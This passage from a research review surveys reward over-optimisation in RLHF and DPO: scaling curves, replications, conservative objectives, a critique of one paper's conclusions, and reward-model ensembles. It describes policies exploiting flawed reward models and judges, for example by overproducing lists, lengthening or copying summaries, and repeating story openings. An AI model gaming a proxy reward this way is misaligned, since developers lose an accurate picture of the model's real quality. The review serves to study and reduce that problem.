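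More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Collecting new labels reduced the held-out loss more than repeating the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

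The KL penalty had no measurable effect on the gold score at a given KL divergence. It made training settle closer to the initial policy, much as stopping early would. This result may depend on the training settings used. If it holds generally, the penalty helps only developers who know roughly where the gold score peaks, and they cannot find that peak without a gold reward, which they do not have outside the experiment.

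### Later tests of the curves

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They found the relationship with data size that Gao and colleagues had been unable to determine. As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score roughly followed a linear function of √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, though a linear function of log M explained 99.0 per cent.

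Either formula implies steeply diminishing returns. If the square-root version continued to hold, a second improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The trend also held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking. However, the noise was random, and the gold model still supplied both the labels and the final scores. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses but did not train a policy, so they did not retest the reinforcement-learning curve.

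The early rise has a theoretical revision. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that exact optimisation raises the average of the optimised reward by

β · [ KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π) ]

The largest possible gain equals σ√(2·KL(π ‖ π₀)), a straight line in d, when the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the initial policy. For other reward distributions, the line is only an approximation. The finding that best-of-n sampling comes much closer than PPO to the largest possible gain agrees with Gao and colleagues' observation that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence inefficiently.

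*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) supports the finding that data size affects trained policies. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gold model labelled data for a TinyLlama proxy. PPO began to over-optimise sooner on the smaller of two datasets, where the proxy was less accurate. The datasets also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

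Gao and colleagues also predicted that collecting new labels during training would help. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, their formula gives an extra gold score of b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay fixed and the distances add up. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses from the latest policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million.

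In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Training the proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best. Training it on only the newest labels, with the same number of labels as in the first round, also prevented the collapse, so the improvement did not come only from more data. Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

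Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked badly because over-optimised policies rarely recovered. This does not directly contradict the prediction, because the prediction assumes short stages and Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round. Their procedure is also not purely offline, since the gold model keeps supplying new labels.

### The decline under DPO

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues compared three objectives that train the policy directly on preference pairs. Let m be the margin in implicit reward between the preferred and dispreferred responses. The losses are

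- DPO: log(1 + e^(−m))
- IPO (Identity Preference Optimization): (m − 1)²
- SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration): max(0, 1 − m)

DPO always rewards a larger margin. SLiC stops pushing once the margin reaches 1, and IPO pulls it back if it goes further.

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Three objectives, three model sizes and seven values of β gave 63 configurations. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall shape of the curves is more reliable than small differences between neighbouring points.

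With all three objectives, win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference policy and then fell. The runs with the weakest KL control often peaked after only 25 per cent of one pass through the data. The model had not yet seen most of the pairs by then, so repeated exposure to the same examples cannot explain the drop.

IPO kept the KL divergence lower at the same β and declined less than DPO or SLiC. Larger models also did better. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference policy and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly matters, but the experiments vary different things, because under DPO the policy also represents the reward, so increasing its size also increases the size of the implicit reward model.

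The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The results therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't show which formula describes the pattern.

Summary length was a plausible cause of the decline, because DPO is known to exaggerate any preference for long responses in its data. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the decline remained and may have become worse. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for smaller models and for runs kept closer to the reference policy. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. A length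 correction does not address the other simple features, and the DPO loss can still favour responses outside the data.

### Evidence from newer models

The hump has reappeared on newer models, though mostly in baseline results from papers that propose a remedy. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, DPO's win rate against its own reference model was well below 50 per cent by the second epoch (pass through the data), so training had made the model worse. *RePO* (2025) reports a hump for a related objective on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The researchers varied a threshold for filtering the data and did not measure KL divergence.

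*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) comes closest to the original design. It uses a gold reward model to score summaries over two epochs and fits Gao and colleagues' curve to the win rates. Nobody appears to have repeated the full 2024 comparison, with its three objectives, three model sizes and seven values of β, on a current model family. An October 2026 review of scaling evidence, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, still relies on Gao and colleagues' two policy sizes and on the contrast between the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models.

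Lowering β can leave the policy closer to the reference model. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), final KL divergence peaked when β was between about 0.0025 and 0.003, and fell at smaller values. A smaller β sets a larger target change in the policy but also weakens the gradient, so the policy may move less when the learning rate is fixed and the number of steps is limited. Comparing methods at the same β can therefore be misleading.

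The largest recent experiment of this kind produced mixed results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned to predict which of two human-written stories had received more votes on Reddit. It labelled other story pairs to train proxy judges, language models that pick the better of two responses instead of giving scores. As each policy learned, it generated new pairs, a frozen proxy judge compared them, and the policy was trained on the results with DPO. The gold model supplied no labels on these new pairs, so the method is offline in the same sense as PPO with a frozen reward model.

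In one set of runs, the smallest β tested, 0.002, gave the highest gold rating, 1,122 Elo, compared with 357 for β = 0.1. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. Over-optimisation would be expected to produce the opposite result. It may not have appeared because the judge saw the policy's new responses, so DPO could not shift probability to them unchecked. The runs were also short and may have ended before any peak in the rating.

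Other runs did decline. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before deciding, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training, at about step 460. Larger policies may have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner. But with a judge that answered directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings, so the effect of policy size seems to depend on the judge.

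### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually assess a reward model by how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly. Rafailov and colleagues computed this accuracy for the implicit rewards of their trained policies and compared it with the policies' win rates. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better summaries, and it disappeared within each model size. Training loss predicted win rates no better than accuracy did.

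Raychev and colleagues found a similar problem with separate judges. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model on held-out stories more often than judges that answered directly. Yet policies trained with the direct-answer judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and their average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

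Comparing checkpoints from a single judge's training avoids that difficulty. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2 to 82.3 per cent between steps 250 and 300, but the earlier checkpoint produced the better policy. The accuracy test used human-written stories, whereas during policy training the judge compared stories written by the policy, and a judge can get better at comparing human-written stories while getting worse at comparing the policy's.

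Accuracy is still informative when reward models differ widely in it. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss withstand optimisation about equally well, regardless of model size and data. Their reward models ranged from near chance to well above it. Among reward models of similar accuracy, the outcome of optimisation probably depends more on rare, serious errors that held-out tests can miss.

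### How far to trust the simulated annotator

Researchers can use a simulated annotator to run tests that would be too expensive with human annotators, such as the best-of-n test up to n = 60,000.

But the gold model is also a learned reward model, with its own faults. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 responses was a sentence about water in potholes damaging vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge". Raychev and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line. Most readers would object to this repetition, but it did not show in the gold ratings.

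The gold and proxy models often have the same architecture and similar pretraining data, so they may share weaknesses. If both overrate confident-sounding answers, optimisation that exploits this will raise both scores, and the experiment will record an improvement. In the study by Raychev and colleagues, the gold model answered directly, like the judges that produced the better policies. When they asked a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the two groups' best stories, it preferred the direct-answer group's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. The gold model can also misjudge responses unlike its training data, so an apparent decline might not be real.

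The choice of evaluation matters even without a gold model. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that two groups of benchmarks favoured different DPO learning rates for each of three Llama models, so a learning rate that looks too high on one measure can look best on another.

A more basic limitation is that the labelling rule cannot change when one model both labels the pairs and scores the results. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it omits any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

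In the 2024 DPO experiments, by contrast, the labelling rule changed between training and assessment, because people labelled the TL;DR pairs but GPT-4 judged the results. If GPT-4 penalises a feature that the annotators liked, win rates could fall as training strengthens that feature, even if the annotators would still approve. Rafailov and colleagues did not measure how much of the decline came from this difference.

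## Experiments on staying close to the training data

Conservative objectives can prevent the collapse that occurs when DPO is trained for too long or with too small a β. Their measured gains over DPO at well-chosen settings have been much smaller, and some disappeared when other research groups repeated the comparison. The measurements in *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) do not support its conclusion that conservative offline training makes later over-optimisation worse.

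### Chi-squared preference optimisation on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation data. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 93,000 pairs, and GPT-4o compared its summaries of 512 posts with summaries from the dataset. The win rates below are averages over three training runs, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) |
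|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

The first row is the usual set-up for DPO, where the difference of 0.7 points is well within the error. χPO does better than DPO when training runs longer or β is smaller. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost always lost, while χPO's won about half the time. χPO's win rate still declined with more training, falling by 8 points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

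The experiment shows that χPO tolerates bad settings, but it gives no clear evidence that χPO's best policy is better than DPO's. This tolerance is still useful because developers cannot easily tell when quality has peaked, and in these runs DPO peaked after only about half a pass through the training data.

Both methods used the same learning rate, batch size and optimiser, but only χPO got extra tuning. Huang and colleagues found that the probability ratio z = π/π₀ could make training unstable, so they replaced the link function z + log z with z^α + γ log z and searched over two values each of α and γ. The settings they list imply that only one of the six χPO results, the one for two passes at β = 0.05, used the original link function, and that the other five used α = 1/4.

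This change weakens the penalty considerably. Suppose a response starts at its reference probability and training raises its implicit reward by 1 at β = 0.005. The ratio z must rise to about 196 under the original function, about 1.6 billion under the one used in the experiment, and about 10^87 under DPO. The results therefore support penalties stronger than KL divergence in general more than the chi-squared penalty in particular.

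### Giving less weight to pairs the policy has left behind

Importance weighting keeps the DPO loss but multiplies each pair's contribution by

w = [ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] · [ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ]

with an upper limit on w to stop a few pairs from dominating. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* derives the weight from a flaw in DPO's regularisation. Near the start of training, the DPO loss contains a term that acts like a KL penalty, but only if the responses come from the current policy. As the policy moves away from its data, the term can start pushing probability towards responses outside the dataset. Reweighting the recorded pairs is meant to imitate samples from the current policy.

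In practice the weight works much like early stopping. If both responses in a pair have fallen to a tenth of their original probability, w is 0.01 and the pair has almost no further influence. DPO often lowers both probabilities, so the weights tend to shrink during training, and the paper reports that the average probability ratio fell. The method stops the recorded pairs from pushing the policy further towards responses that are missing from the data, but it cannot supply information about those responses.

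The paper's main test used a gold reward model both to label TL;DR pairs and to judge the results, so the labelling rule stayed the same. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, trained for two passes at several values of β, with three runs each. At β = 0.01, importance weighting and χPO avoided over-optimisation. Plain DPO, DPO with a fine-tuning term and DPO with a length penalty all over-optimised, and their scores peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data.

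Importance weighting had the highest average win rates across the values of β. At the low value, its KL divergence from the reference policy levelled off at about 30. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and still produced better summaries, so staying closer does not fully explain its advantage. The limit on w needs tuning, and a moderate limit gave the highest win rate of those tested, about 92 per cent.

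A second test trained the models for one pass over Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH), a set of human-labelled conversations, at β = 0.05. GPT-4 favoured the importance-weighted model's responses over the dataset's preferred ones 74.0 per cent of the time, against 71.1 per cent for DPO. The standard deviations across three runs were 0.9 and 0.6 points, so random variation between runs probably does not explain the gap.

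The choice of judge affected win rates more than the choice between most of the methods. DPO with a length penalty won 83.9 per cent of comparisons and ranked second of five methods when a reward model was the judge, but won 58.0 per cent and ranked last when GPT-4 was the judge. Because two judges' win rates for the same method can differ by about 26 points, a 3-point gain measured with one judge is weak evidence of improvement.

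### Adding a fine-tuning term

Liu and colleagues tested their combination of DPO and supervised fine-tuning on two models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and a Gemma model on a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. They used the same β, batch size and learning rate as in the DPO runs and tuned only the weight of the supervised fine-tuning term, choosing 0.005 based on held-out data.

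GPT-4 then compared responses to prompts that had not been used to make this choice. After Liu and colleagues discarded unusable verdicts, 150 comparisons remained for each model. The new objective's win rate against DPO was 56 per cent for Mistral and 54 per cent for Gemma. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from 50 per cent.

The evaluation also included AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions on which a preview version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The new term raised the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4's bias towards long answers, from 21.2 to 23.3 per cent for Mistral and from 15.4 to 15.5 per cent for Gemma.

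The Mistral gain is small compared with the variation between DPO runs. An officially released model, trained with DPO on the same dataset and from the same family of starting models, scored 13.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues' own DPO baseline scored 8 points higher, a gap nearly four times the gain from the fine-tuning term.

As intended, the term kept the probability of preferred responses notably higher during training than DPO did. But a falling probability can be harmless, so this does not show that the term prevents a loss of quality. Liu and colleagues did not plot quality against KL divergence, so their experiments do not show whether the term delays or removes the decline. In the test with a gold reward model at β = 0.01, the term did not prevent an early peak.

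### Robust rewards and dynamic labels

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) report the largest gains over DPO. They distinguish two errors that come from having few comparisons. In the first, a bad response wins a rare comparison by luck, and training makes it too common. In the second, a good response loses by luck, and training suppresses something the original model did well.

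Their method for the first error, called POWER, starts from the same kind of worst-case reward as Liu and colleagues' objective. It replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy term, which favours spreading probability over many responses. With weights of 1/|y|, where |y| is a response's length in tokens, the objective becomes

maximise E[ log σ( β( log π(y⁺)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻)/|y⁻| + 1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻| ) ) + ηβ · log π(y⁺)/|y⁺| ]

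The last term is supervised fine-tuning adjusted for length, and η sets its strength. The objective does not include the reference policy. POWER instead keeps the policy near the preferred responses in the data, which may have come from a different model.

Dynamic labels address the second error. Each label starts at its recorded value, then moves at a rate γ towards the value that would leave the policy unchanged. For a pair with a single label, this target is the policy's current probability that the recorded winner is preferred. If the policy learns slowly from a pair, the label reaches this probability before the policy fits the label, and learning from that pair stops.

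In Rashidinejad and Tian's simplified version, the final margin follows from their two update equations. If a pair starts with a margin of zero, its margin stops at 0.05 when the policy's learning rate on that pair, taking into account how often it appears, is a tenth of γ, and at 1.63 when the rate is ten times γ. Most language datasets contain each pair only once, so any separation between well-covered and badly covered pairs has to come from similar pairs moving the policy in the same direction, rather than from frequency.

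The full method, POWER-DL, combines the two parts. Rashidinejad and Tian tested it on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models in four settings. Two used existing preference pairs, about 7,000 from HelpSteer2 and 61,000 from UltraFeedback. In the other two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five or ten responses to each prompt from those datasets, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair.

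POWER-DL beat DPO on AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure in every setting, by 4.5 to 13.0 points. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the gains were 3.1 to 11.5 points. POWER-DL also maintained or improved the starting model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, while some other methods reduced it.

Conservatism may account for only part of this. SimPO, another baseline, also divides log-probabilities by response length and omits the reference policy, but it has no fine-tuning term and no protection against uncertain labels. On HelpSteer2's existing pairs it scored 25.4 per cent on AlpacaEval, against 18.5 for DPO and 31.5 for POWER-DL. SimPO therefore achieved about half of POWER-DL's gain over DPO without any conservative component. POWER without dynamic labels beat SimPO by 4.2 points in that setting and by 3.7 points with pairs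 generated from UltraFeedback prompts, but the two were within a point of each other in the other two settings. Adding dynamic labels raised POWER's score by 2 to 3.6 points in all four settings.

### Comparing the methods

The table lists the main results. HH results are GPT-4 win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, and TL;DR results are GPT-4o win rates against summaries in the dataset. All others are AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, with length control except in the Llama 3.2 experiment. The last column gives results for importance weighting with Llama 3.2 and for POWER-DL with Llama 3. Scores are comparable only within a row.

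| Study | Model and data | DPO | DPO + fine-tuning | χPO | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia 1B, TL;DR, β = 0.05, one pass | 55.8 | – | 56.5 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 21.2 | 23.3 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 7B, 7,000 mixed pairs | 15.4 | 15.5 | – | – |
| *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* | Llama 3.2 3B, HH | 71.1 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 |
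| *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* | Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2, existing pairs | 18.5 | 18.3 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2, generated pairs | 40.9 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback, existing pairs | 22.5 | 19.1 | 13.2 | 27.0 |
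| Rashidinejad and Tian | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback, generated pairs | 44.2 | 46.0 | 44.3 | 49.0 |

Each method was the best or nearly the best in the paper that introduced it. In other groups' experiments, the fine-tuning term scored no higher than DPO in five of six tests. χPO beat DPO by about a point in two of those tests, matched it in one and trailed by 4 to 9 points in three. The researchers who ran these later comparisons had no stake in the older conservative methods. This makes the comparisons fairer to DPO, but it also means the researchers may have tuned those methods less carefully than their own.

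χPO's two worst results came from Rashidinejad and Tian's existing datasets, whose responses other models had written. It kept up with DPO when the starting model generated the responses. χPO's guarantee requires responses from the reference policy, so this is the pattern the theory would suggest. Four settings cannot establish it, especially as the generated pairs also came with a stronger starting model and a different labeller. Picking the best and worst of several responses also violates the theorem's assumption that both are ordinary samples.

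The TL;DR test with a gold reward model provides the cleanest evidence. It used the same annotator for training labels and evaluation, repeated each run, and plotted win rate against KL divergence, which avoids assuming that equal values of β mean equally strong regularisation. In most of the other experiments, the judge differed from whoever labelled the training pairs, so annotation shift could have raised or lowered any method's score.

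The AlpacaEval differences need more caution. With 805 questions, a win rate between 20 and 45 per cent has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Rashidinejad and Tian report how much these scores vary across training runs. POWER-DL's 13-point gain is much too large for sampling error to explain, but the gains and losses of a point or two elsewhere in the table could be sampling error.

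None of these experiments includes the simplest alternative to a conservative objective, DPO with β and the stopping point chosen on a small set of fresh judgments. Huang and colleagues' DPO runs peaked early, so this baseline might close much of the remaining gap.

### Moving the reference policy

Some training procedures update the reference policy during training, either by replacing it with the current policy at intervals or by blending the two. This lets the policy move further from the original model and keep learning after the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference would have stopped it.

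When a fixed reward r is optimised exactly, each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so k rounds at the same β give the same policy as one round at β/k. In the earlier example of a rare, overrated response, one round at β = 0.2 gives an average gold reward of 0.43. Resetting the reference policy and running a second round is equivalent to one round at β = 0.1, which lowers the average to 0.16.

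Resetting the reference policy can still help when the first round stopped short of the peak. After a reset, however, a small KL divergence from the current reference no longer means that the policy is close to the model whose responses people judged. Experiments that update the reference therefore also need to report the distance from the original policy.

### Does caution make later training worse?

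Sahoo and colleagues' experiment includes one such reset. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback with DPO at β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. Each resulting policy became the reference for a second stage, in which it answered mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and learned from the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. This stage is online only in that the policy generates new responses, which nobody labels.

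The true reward was the share of correct answers. Sahoo and colleagues measured damage from the gap

G(t) = proxy(t) / |proxy(0)| − true(t) / |true(0)|

where t counts training steps, adding up the gap over time and counting it as zero whenever it was negative. The damage scores were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, rising with β. They conclude that conservative offline training makes a policy easier to corrupt later.

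The paper reports the correlation as significant at the 5 per cent level, but three points are too few to establish that. Three values can be ordered in six ways, so a perfect increase arises by chance one time in six, and a perfect ordering in either direction one time in three. The paper also gives no error bars, although the protocol it recommends to others includes at least three runs at each setting.

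The design also increased the strength of the second-stage penalty in proportion to the first-stage β, so at the same distance from its reference, the penalty on the most conservative policy was 7.7 times as strong as on the least conservative one. A strong penalty can slow real improvement as well as reward hacking. If it kept the high-β policy from getting better at mathematics, the gap for that policy would stay nearer zero and random variation would make it positive more often, which would raise the damage score without any extra over-optimisation.

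The gap was negative for most of training. By the paper's definition, this means that the true reward has done better than the proxy, relative to where each began, which is the opposite of over-optimisation. However, the text describes a negative gap as a sign that the proxy overestimates true performance. The damage score includes only the periods when the gap was positive.

Dividing by the starting values also makes the gap depend on an arbitrary offset in the proxy scores. If the average proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 1.0 while accuracy stays the same, the gap is 1. Adding 10 to every proxy score would reduce it to about 0.05, yet leave the training unchanged, since training uses only relative scores. The three policies started from different average scores, so equal changes in behaviour could have produced unequal measured damage.

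The gap in the low-β run fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that this problem was severe. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a starting accuracy of zero followed by an accuracy of 36 per cent would produce a gap of about that size. If so, the low-β run could register damage almost only at checks where it got every answer wrong, and its low score is weak evidence about reward hacking.

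The results also don't support the mechanism that Sahoo and colleagues propose, which is that a high β reduces the policy's entropy, making its outputs less varied and the policy easier to exploit. The three policies began the second stage with nearly equal entropies of 0.81 to 0.82, and the high-β policy's entropy rose slightly during that stage. All three β values are large for DPO, where 0.05 is common, which may explain why the starting policies were so alike.

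The paper's proof also shows entropy rising with β, whereas the proposition it is meant to prove has entropy falling. The proof's result holds only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability. If the reference policy instead gives a bad response a probability of 0.9 and a good one 0.1, moderate training evens out the probabilities and raises the entropy, so a smaller β means more entropy. In general, then, entropy can either rise or fall as β increases.

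By the paper's own measure, the high-β policy's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although its conclusion suggests they were further away. Disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 at the low β setting to 2.03 at the middle and 2.09 at the high. Most of that rise came between the low and middle settings, whereas most of the increase in damage came between the middle and high settings.

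Even a sound version of this experiment would combine several shifts. The reward models were trained on judgments of general chat responses, but the second stage used mathematics problems and the final measure was correctness. Because the prompts and the standard of judgment both changed, a decline in correctness would not show the effect of a change in the policy's responses alone.

A convincing test would vary the offline β and the second-stage penalty independently, for example with every combination of five values of each. With five values, a perfect ordering would also be much less likely to occur by chance (one in 120). Each combination would need several runs, and the offline values should include the range developers use, down to about 0.01. Including a policy with no DPO training would show whether the first stage matters.

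Experiments should measure damage as how far the true reward falls from its peak while the proxy keeps rising, in units that do not depend on the starting scores. To isolate response shift, the same simulated annotator should label the preference data and score the results on held-out prompts of the same kind. The claim would gain support if damage still rose with the offline β when the second-stage penalty stayed fixed.

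## Experiments on ensembles and uncertainty estimates

Conservative objectives penalise distance from the training data even where the learned score is still accurate. With a good uncertainty estimate, a method could lower the score only where it is likely to be wrong. The usual estimate is the disagreement within an ensemble of several reward models. In experiments, ensembles have delayed over-optimisation and sometimes prevented it, but they miss errors that all their members share, such as those produced by annotation shift.

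### From disagreement to a penalty

An ensemble gives each response several scores, but training needs a single number. Developers usually take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three reward models score response A at 4, 1 and 1, and all three score response B at 1.5. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 2 for A's scores and zero for B's.

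| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1 | 1.5 |

A has the higher mean because of one high score, but B ranks higher under the other two rules. For the variance rule, this holds whenever λ is above 0.25.

The minimum and the variance make sense only if the members' scores share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry model does not guarantee. If the first reward model subtracts 3 from both responses, its preference between them stays the same, but A's scores become 1, 1 and 1, and B's become −1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The mean still favours A by 0.5, but the other two rules now favour A too. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls every member's scores towards the same zero.

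### Why pretraining matters

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules with a simulated annotator. The ensembles had five members with different random seeds, and some runs flipped 25 per cent of the training labels at random. In best-of-n sampling, the minimum and variance rules practically eliminated the decline in gold score and improved the final score by up to 70 per cent. With PPO, they reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

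Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. Two tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other for an assistant's replies. In the third, the reward models scored whether a summary was consistent with its source.

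The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on the two preference tasks, when reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses.

A likely reason is that the labels constrain the scores of responses similar to those in the data, while the scores of unfamiliar responses depend on features learned in pretraining. Five ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model extrapolate in similar ways, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

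The results fit this explanation. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, with the largest reward models and the mean rule, the win rate against the starting policy was 90.0 per cent for ensembles that differed in pretraining, 87.3 per cent for those that differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3 per cent for single reward models. The choice of rule mattered less, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall.

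Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from where they started. With single reward models, and often with fine-tuning ensembles, the judge's score fell while the training objective kept rising. With pretraining ensembles, this happened only with the smallest reward models.

The judge in these comparisons was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation in the reinforcement-learning runs when they instead used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those labels. A judge trained on the same annotations can therefore understate over-optimisation.

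### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five ways in which the trained policies exploited every member of a pretraining ensemble. On the assistant task, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's outputs were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied far more of the original text. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

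Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the models' bias toward lists probably came from how they extrapolated rather than from the labels.

None of the three rules can correct an error that all the ensemble members share. If all three members give a bad response a score of 3, the mean and the minimum are both 3 and the variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimisation takes the policy.

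### What more members can remove

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a theorem about the mean rule that explains the successes and failures. They treat each ensemble member as an independent draw from the reward models that a training procedure could produce. Let r̄ be the average over all such reward models, and R_n the mean of n members. As n grows, the expected difference in gold reward between the policy optimised for R_n and the policy optimised for r̄ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

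If r̄ equals the gold reward, training with a large enough ensemble performs as well as optimising the gold reward directly, but if r̄ is biased, adding members only makes training converge more reliably on the biased policy.

In the earlier example, one bad response has a probability of 0.001 and a true reward of −1, while every other response has a reward of 0. Suppose each reward model independently overrates or underrates the bad response by 2, with equal chance. At β = 0.1, training on a single reward model gives the bad response an average probability of 48 per cent, because the model overrates it half the time and its probability then rises to 96 per cent. Training on the mean of five models lowers the average to 3 per cent, because the bad response becomes likely only if all five overrate it. If every model always overrates it by 2, its probability is 96 per cent regardless of the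 number of models.
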